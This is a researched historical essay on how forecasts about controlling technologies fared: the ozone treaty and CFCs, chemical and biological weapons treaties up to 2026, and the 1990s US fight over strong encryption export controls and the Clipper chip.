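Most early substitutes had drawbacks. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) still damage ozone, though less than CFCs, so members later set deadlines for them too. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) don't damage ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 commits countries to cut HFC consumption. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) gives the target as an 80% cut by 2047. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024.

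### Why DuPont changed its position

The American company DuPont had sold CFCs since the 1930s under the name Freon and made about a quarter of the world's supply. In 1974 one of its managers told Congress that the company would stop making them if credible evidence showed a threat to health. For the next decade DuPont said the evidence was not strong enough, and around 1980, when new American rules began to look unlikely, it cut back its search for substitutes.

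The industry's position first shifted in September 1986, when the industry alliance came out in favour of a limit on the growth of worldwide CFC production, and DuPont said that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. DuPont still opposed a phase-out. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to three senators that the science did not point to a need for dramatic cuts. On 15 March a panel of more than a hundred scientists convened by NASA reported that ozone over the populated middle latitudes of the northern hemisphere had declined by 1.7% to 3% between 1969 and 1986. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

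On the scientific account, DuPont kept its 1974 promise once the evidence arrived. Others think it saw a business opportunity. Maxwell and Briscoe argue in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that DuPont used regulation strategically. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue and were not very profitable, since many firms could make them. Substitutes would sell for several times as much, and few competitors had the money and chemists to develop them. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson doubts that DuPont had a lead in developing substitutes, because it had largely stopped its research on them years earlier.

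The dates favour the scientific explanation for the final step. DuPont's commercial interests stayed the same between 4 and 24 March, and the main change was the panel's report. The 1986 decision looks more commercial. An environmental group had sued the EPA to make it regulate CFCs, so American producers faced possible limits that would not apply to their European and Japanese rivals, whereas a global limit would apply to all of them. It also helped that CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, since a company that made nothing else might have found the same evidence much harder to accept.

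### Production, and a world without the treaty

Countries used about 1.1 million tonnes of CFCs in 1986, weighted by how much ozone each type destroys. By 2004 they used about 70,000 tonnes, nearly all of it in developing countries, and legal production for general uses ended in 2010. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by roughly a third since about 2000, relative to their level before the ozone hole.

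In *What Would Have Happened to the Ozone Layer if Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) Had Not Been Regulated?*, Newman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world in which production of ozone-depleting substances grew by 3% a year, doubling about every 23 years. By 2020 the simulated world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone, and by 2065 it had lost 67%. In the 2050s ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics collapsed to almost nothing, through the kind of reactions that cause the Antarctic ozone hole. By 2060 the ultraviolet light that burns skin had more than doubled in summer in the northern middle latitudes.

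Young and colleagues (2021), in *The Montreal Protocol Protects the Terrestrial Carbon Sink*, also counted the harm that ultraviolet light does to plants. They estimated that without the treaty, plants and soils would have held 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon by the end of this century. That carbon would have raised the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air by 115 to 235 parts per million and warmed the planet by 0.5 to 1.0°C, on top of the warming from the CFCs themselves, which are strong greenhouse gases.

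Models of this kind come closer than most evidence to testing a conditional forecast, because the chemistry is well understood, but they cannot show what governments would have done. It is hard to believe that people would have kept buying more CFCs each year until 2065 while two-thirds of the ozone layer disappeared. The United States and a few other countries had restricted spray cans without any treaty, and more would surely have acted as the damage grew. The figures therefore show how dangerous unrestricted growth would have been, but overstate how much of the rescue was due to this agreement. Still, CFCs last so long that even a delay of ten or twenty years would have done damage lasting much of a century.

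Molina and Rowland's warnings are an unusually clear example of a self-defeating forecast. Their paper led to research that brought about the spray-can bans and the treaty, and measured concentrations of the chemicals began to decline after production fell. The causal link between Kennedy's warnings about nuclear weapons and what followed is much weaker.

### Smuggling in the 1990s

The staggered deadlines created a black market. After 1995, American and European firms could no longer make CFCs for most purposes, but factories in China and India still could. Russia missed its deadline and kept producing them. Millions of American cars had air conditioners that ran on CFC-12. The United States also taxed CFCs, at $5.35 a pound in 1995, which was several times what the chemical cost abroad. Smugglers could therefore undercut legal sellers and still make a large profit.

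Some smugglers labelled new CFCs as recycled, because importers could legally bring in recycled CFCs. Others declared a cargo as in transit to Latin America and then sold it in the United States, or hid cylinders behind other goods. In the mid-1990s, customs officers in Miami described CFCs as the most lucrative contraband after cocaine. Common estimates put the worldwide illegal trade at around 20,000 tonnes a year.

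The smuggling was a serious breach, but the amount was less than 2% of what the world had used in 1986. American agencies set up a joint task force and prosecuted dozens of smugglers. In 1997 the treaty's members agreed to require licenses for all imports and exports of the controlled chemicals, which made false labels easier to catch. Donor countries paid Russia to close its CFC plants, which it did by the end of 2000. Demand also fell as the old cars were scrapped. Smuggling continued on a smaller scale, mostly in Asia, until developing countries reached their own phase-out deadline.

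### The unexpected CFC-11 emissions

Scientists reported a more worrying breach in 2018. CFC-11 was the main gas for blowing insulating foam, and countries had reported almost no production of it since 2006. Old foam and refrigerators still leak the gas, but as those leaks dwindled, its concentration in the air should have fallen faster and faster. Montzka and colleagues (2018) found in *An Unexpected and Persistent Increase in Global Emissions of Ozone-Depleting CFC-11* that the decline had instead slowed by about half after 2012, and calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%. Faster leaking from old products could not easily explain this, so they concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 again. The gas was building up more in the northern hemisphere than in the southern, and air samples from Hawaii suggested that the extra emissions came from eastern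 Asia.

In the summer of 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam companies, and 18 of them, in ten provinces, said they used CFC-11. The New York Times found similar evidence in Shandong province. Companies said CFC-11 was cheaper than the legal alternative, whose supply was shrinking because the treaty restricted that chemical too.

In 2019, Rigby and colleagues confirmed where much of the new CFC-11 was coming from in *Increase in CFC-11 Emissions from Eastern China Based on Atmospheric Observations*. They used frequent measurements from stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, where the concentration of CFC-11 jumped when the wind blew from certain parts of the mainland. With computer models of the weather, they traced these jumps to sources mainly in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Emissions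 from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, which accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. Nobody has located the rest with confidence, because few monitoring stations are close enough to other industrial regions.

Chinese authorities inspected foam makers, seized CFC-11 and shut down illegal plants, which quickly reduced emissions. Two papers in *Nature* in 2021 reported that global emissions had fallen to about 52,000 tonnes in 2019, close to the average for 2008 to 2012, and that emissions from eastern China had returned to their level before the increase. Some of the illegal gas is still sealed inside foam in buildings and will leak out over decades. *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds no comparable relapse for CFC-12, the other main type, and treats the decline as evidence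 that the phase-out there succeeded.

The cheating went on for about five years before anyone published proof of it, and it stopped within about two years of publication. The treaty relies on countries to report their own production, so detection depended on scientists who measured the air independently, and on the luck that the factories were upwind of two good monitoring stations. At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, members discussed building more stations in regions that lack them, but could not agree on how these would operate and adopted no decision.

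### Feedstocks and the state of the ozone layer in 2026

The largest known gap in the treaty today is the legal use of ozone-depleting chemicals as feedstock for making other chemicals. In the 1990s the treaty's technical experts estimated that well-run factories would let only about 0.5% of their feedstock chemicals escape, and expected total feedstock emissions to fall by 2000. This forecast of containment failed. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, report that feedstock use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and that typically about 3.6% of production escapes: 2.5% while a factory makes the chemical, 0.5% in distribution and 0.6% when another process uses it up. They estimate 4.3% for carbon tetrachloride, the most damaging of these sources.

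Part of the growth comes from the substitutes. Manufacturers use carbon tetrachloride to make some of the newest refrigerants, which are replacing HFCs because they warm the climate less. Other feedstocks go into plastics, including one used in electric car batteries. Reimann and colleagues projected when a standard measure of stratospheric chlorine and bromine would return to its 1980 level over the middle latitudes. They estimated 2066 if factories cut their leaks to 0.5%, and about 2073, with a range of 2072 to 2077, if factories go on leaking as they do now. The projection depends on uncertain demand, above all for the new refrigerants, but the leaks are large enough that even slower growth would cause some delay.

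Recovery dates usually come from the members' scientific assessment, which WMO and the UN Environment Programme publish every four years. *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), a page on the new edition by the US oceanic and atmospheric agency NOAA, lists a 55-page executive summary and gives the end of 2026 as the release date for the full report. The 2022 edition projected that, if policies stayed the same, ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The 2040 date is much earlier than the 2066 date given by Reimann and colleagues because theirs is for chlorine rather than ozone. Rising greenhouse gases cool the upper stratosphere, which slows the destruction of ozone there, so ozone can recover while some of the extra chlorine remains.

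The size of the hole in a single year is weak evidence about this trend. In 2025 the hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). In 2026 it was the seventh largest in 48 years of records. NOAA (2026) attributes this to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica. The ozone scientist Paul Newman, quoted by NOAA, estimates that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels.

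Funding for the remaining work is falling. The Multilateral Fund received a record $965 million for 2024 to 2026. The Environmental Investigation Agency, which campaigns for stronger controls, estimated that the fund would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for the next three years. In Kigali, members agreed on $695 million, of which only $360 million is new. The Ozone Secretariat considers this amount adequate. Members also failed to agree on better licensing and stronger measures against illegal trade, and postponed the decision until 2027.

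## Chemical and biological weapons, 1980s to 2026

A chemical weapon is a man-made poison, such as chlorine or the nerve agent sarin, and a biological weapon is a disease-causing microbe or a toxin from a living thing. Much of the equipment for producing either has ordinary uses in industry and medicine, so many people in the 1980s thought that almost any country could acquire these weapons. Officials who wanted to stop them seemed to lack an advantage that the negotiators of the Montreal Protocol had, which was that large chemical companies made nearly all of the world's CFCs. If control works only where a crucial material is scarce, chemical and biological weapons should have spread widely.

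### The "poor man's atomic bomb"

In October 1988 William Webster, the director of the CIA, predicted that chemical warfare would be "one of the most serious threats to world peace" in the coming years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Libya Builds Huge Poison Gas Plant, CIA Chief Says*. This prediction is too vague to score. In February 1989 he told a Senate committee that as many as 20 countries might be developing chemical weapons and that 10 or more were working on biological ones. In a speech that March, *Remarks at Town Hall of California* (Webster, 1989), he added that only five countries had possessed chemical weapons twenty years earlier. He noted that people called chemical and biological weapons "the poor man's atomic bomb" and described them as cheap, "readily obtainable" and harder to detect and control than nuclear arms.

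Webster was describing the situation in 1989, and he thought that international agreements could limit the spread. Gordon Oehler, who took over the CIA's Nonproliferation Center in 1992, forecast that over the next decade many countries from North Africa to South Asia would put nuclear, chemical or biological warheads on their missiles if international efforts failed to curtail them. Governments did step up those efforts, so his forecast remains untested. Still, anyone who extrapolated from Webster's trend, a rise from five countries to twenty, would have expected many more by 2000.

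The number of countries believed to have or seek chemical weapons fell instead of rising. Harris (2002), in *Prepared Statement by Elisa D. Harris*, told the Senate that US officials had put the number trying to acquire them at about two dozen in 1997, and the number with programmes at about a dozen in January 2001. Tucker (2010), in *The Future of Chemical Weapons*, counts nearly twenty possessors in the 1980s and about six in 2010. These figures don't all measure the same thing, since a country can try to acquire a weapon without ever having one, and some of the early suspicions may have been wrong. But at least part of the decline was real, because India and South Korea declared stockpiles they had never acknowledged, and eleven countries declared that they had, or had once had, plants for making chemical weapons.

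The weapons were also less "readily obtainable" than Webster's speech implied. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Chief Cites Firms' Weapons Aid to 3rd World* reports his February testimony that West European companies had knowingly played a crucial role in developing chemical weapons in Libya, Iran, Iraq and Syria. Exporting countries could therefore restrict this help, even though the materials were much more common than plutonium.

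### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, concluded in 1993, took effect in April 1997. It bans the development, production, possession, transfer and use of any toxic chemical except for peaceful purposes and defence against chemical attack. The ban therefore covers a newly invented poison as soon as someone makes it for use as a weapon.

Inspectors can't watch every chemical, so the treaty lists known agents and their ingredients in three schedules. These determine which factories a member must declare and open to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's inspectorate in The Hague. A member can also demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state. Tucker found that no member had done so in the treaty's first dozen years. The accuser has to present evidence, and an inspection that finds nothing may help a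 guilty state look innocent.

Members also had to declare their existing weapons and destroy them under supervision. By late 2009 they had declared 71,194 tonnes of chemical agents and destroyed about 56% of that amount. The United States and Russia, which held most of the total, both missed the final deadline of April 2012. Tucker worried that this would damage the treaty's credibility, but both countries continued destroying their stockpiles. According to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, which completed the destruction of all declared stockpiles worldwide.

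The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside it, and analysts have long suspected the first three of having chemical weapons.

### Syria, Russia and the limits of inspection

Syria joined the convention in 2013 to avoid air strikes after a sarin attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus. Estimates of the death toll vary, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026) gives more than 1,400. President Bashar al-Assad's government declared 26 sites, and by 2016 the programme seemed to be gone. OPCW investigators later established that Syria had used chemical weapons several times since 2014. In January 2026 they also found reasonable grounds to believe that an air force helicopter had dropped a chlorine cylinder on Kafr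 Zeita in October 2016. The Brussels Times' *OPCW implicates Syrian air force as EU condemns chemical weapon attacks* (2026) reports that the attack injured 35 named people and affected dozens more.

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors into places he had kept closed. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets (Associated Press, *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). The OPCW believes there may be about 100 undeclared sites. Fernando Arias, its head at the time, said the finds confirmed that Assad's government had hidden the true size of its programme (Infostart, *Rejtett vegyifegyver-készletekre bukkantak Szíriában*, 2026). In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. In early November they found what was probably more equipment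 for making or using chemical weapons.

Inspectors had suspected for years that Syria's declaration was incomplete, but they could not find the hidden weapons until the government fell. The treaty removed the arsenal Assad declared, but it could not stop him from lying about the rest or from turning to chlorine, which every industrial country uses.

Assassins have also used these weapons. North Korean agents killed Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of the country's leader, with the nerve agent VX at Kuala Lumpur airport in 2017. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, from November 2026, Britain blames Russian operatives for the 2018 attack in Salisbury, which led to the death of Dawn Sturgess. The poison was a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet chemists developed. Britain also lists the poisoning of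 the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a similar agent in 2020, and considers it highly likely that another toxin killed him in 2024. Russia denies these accusations. The evidence is strongest for the 2018 and 2020 attacks because OPCW laboratories confirmed what the poison was, though that alone does not establish who used it.

Britain also accuses Russia of using riot control agents, such as tear gas, against Ukrainian troops. The convention allows police to use these agents but forbids them as a method of warfare. Ukraine published its own investigation in November 2026, and Britain says the OPCW confirmed that the investigation's methods met OPCW standards. The OPCW has not yet determined who was responsible. There are also unproven reports of chemical attacks in Sudan.

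The OPCW is short of money to pursue these cases. TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026) reports that the OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, told members in November that they still owed about 20 million euros, a quarter of the 2026 budget. She also said she had asked every division to pause operational activities from 1 December.

### A treaty without inspectors

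The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it created no inspectorate. The Soviet Union helped create the treaty and violated it from the start. It expanded its military programme from the early 1970s with a network of supposedly civilian laboratories under an organisation called Biopreparat.

Outsiders knew little about the Soviet biological weapons programme for years. In May 1989 the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson testified that, to the best of his knowledge, no nation had a stockpile of biological weapons (Senate Governmental Affairs Committee, *Global Spread of Chemical and Biological Weapons*, 1990). That October Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and revealed how large the programme was. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that it had existed.

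Harris lists ten other countries that had biological programmes when the treaty was concluded, that started them later, or that the United States accused of having them by the late 1980s: North Korea, Egypt, Israel, Iraq, South Africa, China, Iran, Syria, Libya and Taiwan. All except Israel had signed or joined the treaty.

In the 1990s, members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to fix its lack of inspections. A draft agreement of April 2001 would have required them to declare the facilities that could most easily serve a weapons programme, accept random visits and submit to investigations. That July, the Bush administration rejected the draft as too weak to catch cheaters and too intrusive for American companies and defence laboratories. Negotiations collapsed, and the treaty still has no inspections.

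American counts of suspected biological weapons programmes fell even without inspections, from at least thirteen in 2002 to six in the State Department's 2005 report, according to the Arms Control Association. The department's 2025 report discusses four countries: China, North Korea, Iran and Russia. Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025) quotes the department's judgement that North Korea has a "dedicated, national-level offensive" programme. If these counts are roughly right, inspections can't be the only reason states give up such weapons. But analysts missed the scale of the Soviet programme for over a decade, and without inspections they could miss another.

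### Why so few governments wanted them

The United States gave up biological weapons unconditionally in 1969, before any treaty required it. Meselson explained the reasons to the senators. A country with nuclear weapons had no need for a second strategic weapon that was less predictable, harder to aim and useless against fortified military sites. Biological weapons were also much cheaper than nuclear ones, which was a reason to abandon them, because American research was pioneering a technology that poorer enemies could easily copy.

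Chemical weapons have had limited military value against prepared troops. Tucker estimates that gas caused about a million casualties in the First World War, including about 90,000 deaths, or around 1% of the war's military dead. Iraq used gas more effectively against Iran in the 1980s because many Iranian soldiers had no working masks. Iraq's worst gas attack killed an estimated 5,000 people in the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988, most of them civilians with no protection and no means of striking back.

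Fear of retaliation helped keep gas off the battlefields of Europe in the Second World War. Germany had nerve agents and the Allies did not, but German intelligence wrongly concluded that the Allies had discovered them too. Stigma has been a less reliable restraint. Iraq began using mustard gas in 1983, and when other governments did not condemn it, Saddam Hussein moved on to nerve agents in 1984. Since the Chemical Weapons Convention, even governments that use these weapons deny it, which suggests that they expect to face some consequences for admitting it.

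Syria is also a good test of the comparison with the atomic bomb. Tucker described its chemical arsenal as a partial counterweight to Israel's nuclear weapons. But when Assad used sarin in 2013, the United States threatened to bomb Syria. He surrendered his declared stockpile to prevent the attack, a kind of bargain that countries with nuclear weapons have not had to make.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the forecasts of mass attack

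Terrorist groups care less about retaliation and stigma, so practical difficulty matters more for them. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, had about $1 billion in assets and university-trained scientists, and it wanted to kill on an enormous scale. In March 1995 its members released sarin on the Tokyo subway during the morning rush hour. Harris gives the toll as 12 dead and 1,000 injured. The cult had also attempted nine biological attacks, none of which caused any casualties. A month after the subway attack, two Americans with far less money killed 168 people in Oklahoma City with a truck bomb.

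Harris concludes that terrorists will probably need help from a state programme to use these weapons successfully. She cites the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001, because the anthrax almost certainly came from the US biological defence programme. But Aum is only one case, and it rushed the subway attack because it expected a police raid. Biotechnology has become cheaper and easier since 1995, so Aum's failures are weaker evidence about what a similar group could do now.

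The Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism, which Congress had created, made the best-known forecast in December 2008. Its report, *World at Risk*, judged that "unless the world community acts decisively and with great urgency", terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013. It expected a biological weapon rather than a nuclear one. The Cato Institute's *Predicting Alarmism* complained that the report never explained how the commission had arrived at these odds, and Henry Sokolski, a commission member, also criticised the prediction. Graham Allison, another member, had made a very similar forecast about nuclear terrorism in 2004, so the two forecasts are not independent.

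No such attack happened by the deadline. In April 2013 a man in Mississippi mailed letters containing the toxin ricin to President Barack Obama and a senator, but they hurt nobody and can hardly be called weapons of mass destruction. The Islamic State group used chemical weapons in Syria, but only after 2013, and the commission had left chemical weapons out of its report.

The forecast applied only if the world did not act decisively. In January 2010 the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism (2010) repeated its warning in a report card that gave the US government an F for its ability to respond quickly to a biological attack. By the commission's own standard, then, the world had not acted decisively, so the forecast applied, and it failed. One miss is modest evidence against a probability slightly above one half, but it counts more heavily against the view that an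 attack was nearly certain.

In 2017 Martin Rees, Britain's astronomer royal, bet the psychologist Steven Pinker $400 that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. Bioerror meant something that has the same effect as a terrorist attack but arises "from inadvertence rather than evil intent" (quoted in Ostertag, *All We Have Is Each Other*). Casualties would ideally include people who needed hospital treatment. Rees argued that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological disaster, and that regulations would be no better enforced than drug laws. Pinker replied that people overestimate the odds of disasters they can easily imagine.

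Covid-19 then killed about 1.8 million people in 2020, by official counts, but that death toll meets only half of the bet's terms. Rees wins if the virus escaped from a laboratory, and Pinker wins if it spread naturally from animals. The Star's *The next global disaster is on its way, and we aren’t ready* (2021) nevertheless declared that Rees had clearly won. Matt Ridley, a science writer, expected Rees to have to pay but thought this would be the wrong result. The bet was still unsettled in June 2021, six months after the deadline, when Rees and Pinker discussed in the New Statesman whether it was time to name a winner (*Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, 2021).

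Experts still disagree about the cause. In January 2025 the CIA judged a laboratory origin more likely, but with low confidence. That June a panel advising the World Health Organization found that the available evidence favoured an animal origin, but it could not rule out a laboratory leak because China had not shared the necessary data. The forecast therefore remains unresolved years after its deadline. If evidence of a leak emerges, Rees will have been right about the event. But a leak would not confirm his argument that thousands or millions of people would have the means to cause such a disaster, because the accident would have happened in a professional laboratory.

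## Strong encryption, 1991 to 2026

Strong encryption spread much as its advocates had forecast, although the US government spent the 1990s trying to slow it. In 1991 the main users were governments and banks. By 2026 almost every phone and web browser used it, usually without the owner noticing. Making it required only a computer and published mathematics, with no need for a factory or scarce materials.

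Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. In older systems the same key scrambled and unscrambled the message, so two people had to share it secretly before they could exchange encrypted messages. In 1976 the American researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method that removed this need, called public-key encryption. Each user has two linked keys, one public and one private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it, so two strangers can communicate secretly over a line that others are tapping.

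RSA, the best-known form of public-key encryption, relies on two prime numbers being easy to multiply but hard to recover from their product. Suppose the primes are 3 and 11. The public key is their product, 33, together with the number 3. To send the number 4, a correspondent raises it to the third power (64), divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The key's owner has used the two primes to work out a private number, 7. Raising 31 to the seventh power and dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, the original message. Anyone can factor 33 and find the 7, but if the primes are hundreds of digits long, no known method can factor their product in a useful time on today's computers.

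Until the 1970s, advanced cryptography in the United States was largely confined to the military, diplomats and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Strong encryption in foreign hands made the NSA's work harder, so American law listed encryption products as munitions and required exporters to get a licence from the State Department. Americans could still make, sell and use any encryption they liked at home.

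### Forecasts on both sides

Eric Hughes, a founder of the cypherpunks, predicted in a March 1993 manifesto that cryptography "will ineluctably spread over the whole globe" (quoted by Elon University). The cypherpunks were a loose group of programmers who wanted to protect privacy with software. Hughes also wrote that "software can't be destroyed", according to the copy kept by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American civil-liberties group.

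At least one civil-liberties group thought the controls had an effect. In April 1993 EFF (1993) complained that export rules had "effectively denied most people easy access to robust encryption". The complaint is compatible with Hughes's forecast if the rules could keep encryption from ordinary customers but not from people determined to have it.

The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) judged that widespread civilian use of cryptography in the United States and abroad was "inevitable in the long run", partly because governments would find it very hard to control. A committee of 16 experts, 13 of whom had security clearances, wrote the report, which advised the US government to relax export controls gradually but not abolish them.

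Officials were more confident about key escrow, a system in which someone else keeps a copy of the user's key so that the police can obtain it. Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer, made two conditional forecasts. He argued in *Wired* in 1994 that society could prevent terrorists and gangsters from plotting with impunity on public networks "as long as legitimate businesses use key escrow", according to Elon University. He also warned of a world in which every criminal would gain "a guaranteed refuge from the police".

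The National Research Council committee concluded, after talking to senior officials, that export controls were meant only to delay the spread of strong encryption. Intelligence officials accepted that they would be able to read less and less in the long run. The dispute over exports was therefore mostly about how much delay the government could get, and whether that delay justified the harm to American companies and their customers.

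### PGP and the printed book

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, finished Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program that let people use public-key encryption for their messages on ordinary computers. The Senate was considering a bill that urged makers of communications equipment to ensure that the government could obtain readable messages. Zimmermann gave PGP away, others posted it on the internet, and people abroad soon had copies.

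Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for illegally exporting a munition, but dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. They gave no reason, so their decision does not show whether they could have convicted him. A conviction might have frightened other programmers, but it could not have removed the copies of PGP already in circulation.

The export rules were also much stricter about disks than about books. In 1994 the State Department let the engineer Phil Karn export a cryptography textbook containing printed source code, but not a disk with the same code. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could read. Two years later PGP's developers printed the code of a new version in several volumes, and volunteers in Europe scanned and corrected the pages to produce a legal international edition. The volunteers had to do this slow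 work only once per version, because everyone else could copy the result.

### The Clipper chip

The government's main alternative, announced on 16 April 1993, was the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed for telephones. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) promised a voluntary product that would be "more secure, more convenient, and less expensive than others readily available today".

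The plan began with a telephone device that AT&T announced in 1992, which encrypted calls so well that wiretaps would be useless. Officials persuaded the company to replace its encryption with Clipper and agreed to buy many of the new devices, which cost more than $1,000 each. Matt Blaze, a cryptographer who then worked in AT&T's research laboratories, gives this account in his retrospective *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011). He writes that AT&T was the only company that ever made a full product based on the system.

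Each chip had its own permanent key, and two separate agencies would each hold one part of it. When two people made a call, their chips agreed on a temporary key for that conversation. The sender's chip then transmitted a 128-bit block, the Law Enforcement Access Field, which contained:

- the chip's serial number (32 bits)
- the temporary key, encrypted with the chip's permanent key (80 bits)
- a checksum, a number that let the receiving chip check the block (16 bits)

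The chip encrypted the whole block with another key that all Clipper chips shared. Police with a warrant would record the call, decrypt the block to read the serial number, and ask the two agencies for their parts of the permanent key. With both parts, the police could recover the temporary key and decrypt the conversation.

For this to work, users had to send a genuine block. The receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had accepted one, but it did not have the sender's permanent key, so it could verify only the checksum and not the encrypted temporary key inside. Blaze found that the checksum had 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible values. A user could feed made-up blocks to a chip until one passed, which took about that many attempts, and send that block with the call. The call would still have the NSA's strong encryption and the other phone would work normally, but the police would recover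 only nonsense.

The New York Times reported the flaw on its front page in 1994. The US standards agency NIST (1994) replied that key escrow had met its basic design objective and would provide the privacy Americans wanted. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who had helped evaluate Clipper for the government, also thought the flaw did not undermine the plan. They had a point, since most criminals would not have built a special device to forge the blocks, but a criminal willing to take that trouble could more easily have used PGP.

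Blaze himself thinks escrow would have failed even without the flaw. A database of everyone's keys would have been a tempting target for thieves and spies. Companies could add encryption to their software for almost nothing, while Clipper required them to buy a chip. The White House had wrongly forecast a cheaper product, and most businesses never met Baker's condition.

### What the export limits achieved

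The export limits had more effect than escrow. From 1992, companies could fairly easily export mass-market software that used secret keys of at most 40 bits and exchanged them using RSA keys of at most 512 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all.

Two demonstrations showed how weak 40-bit keys were. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers to find the 40-bit key protecting a test order to Netscape's online shop in eight days. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same in eight days with a single $83,000 computer, which could have tried every key in about 15 days. At that speed, trying every 128-bit key would take more than a trillion trillion years.

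Netscape sold a version of its web browser with 128-bit encryption in American shops. The version it offered for download had weaker encryption to meet the export rules, because foreigners could download it too. Most Americans chose the download because it was easier to get. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with 40-bit encryption, which American customers could replace but often would not. The export rules therefore weakened the protection of Americans, even though Americans could legally use stronger encryption.

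The National Research Council committee concluded that the controls had significantly slowed the use of cryptography worldwide. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, and foreign companies had not filled the gap. The committee added that few Americans used encryption either, so some of the delay probably came from lack of interest. The controls did little against major powers, which made their own encryption.

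Some of the weak encryption outlasted the export rules by 15 years. In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker who controlled part of a network could alter a browser's opening message to make it appear to request export-grade encryption. Many servers still offered a 512-bit key in response, and several major browsers wrongly accepted it. The attacker could then factor the key within hours, for about $100 of rented computing, and read or change traffic between the browser and the site. The Logjam attack, published two months later, exploited the export-grade version of a different key exchange, and DROWN, in 2016, exploited 40-bit encryption in an obsolete protocol. Programming errors and neglected servers contributed, but the weak options existed because companies had built them to satisfy the export rules.

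### How the government gave way

In July 1996 Vice President Al Gore proposed a "global key management infrastructure" in which trusted private companies would hold spare keys. IEEE (1996), a newsletter from the engineering society's security group, reported that he won little support from industry or privacy advocates. In October the government offered to let companies export 56-bit encryption for two years if they committed to developing key escrow, which officials now called key recovery. According to EPIC's *key recovery*, a page by a privacy group, exports without key recovery would become illegal again after the two years.

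That ban never came. In July 1998 EFF showed that 56-bit keys were also too short by building a machine, for less than $250,000, that found one in under three days. In September the government dropped the key recovery condition for 56-bit products. In September 1999 it announced that it would allow exports of mass-market products with keys of any length after a single technical review, except to a few embargoed countries. The new rules took effect in January 2000.

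Meanwhile, courts were considering whether the export controls were constitutional. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 after the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech under the First Amendment, and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on publication because it had no deadlines and no review by a court. An appeals panel agreed by two to one in May 1999. The full appeals court set that ruling aside to rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before the court could decide. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, but did not rule on whether the export controls violated it.

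### Which causes mattered

Hughes's forecast about encryption came true, though he gave no date. He also expected anonymous payment systems to spread with it, which has only partly happened. Cryptocurrencies exist, but most everyday payments still identify the payer.

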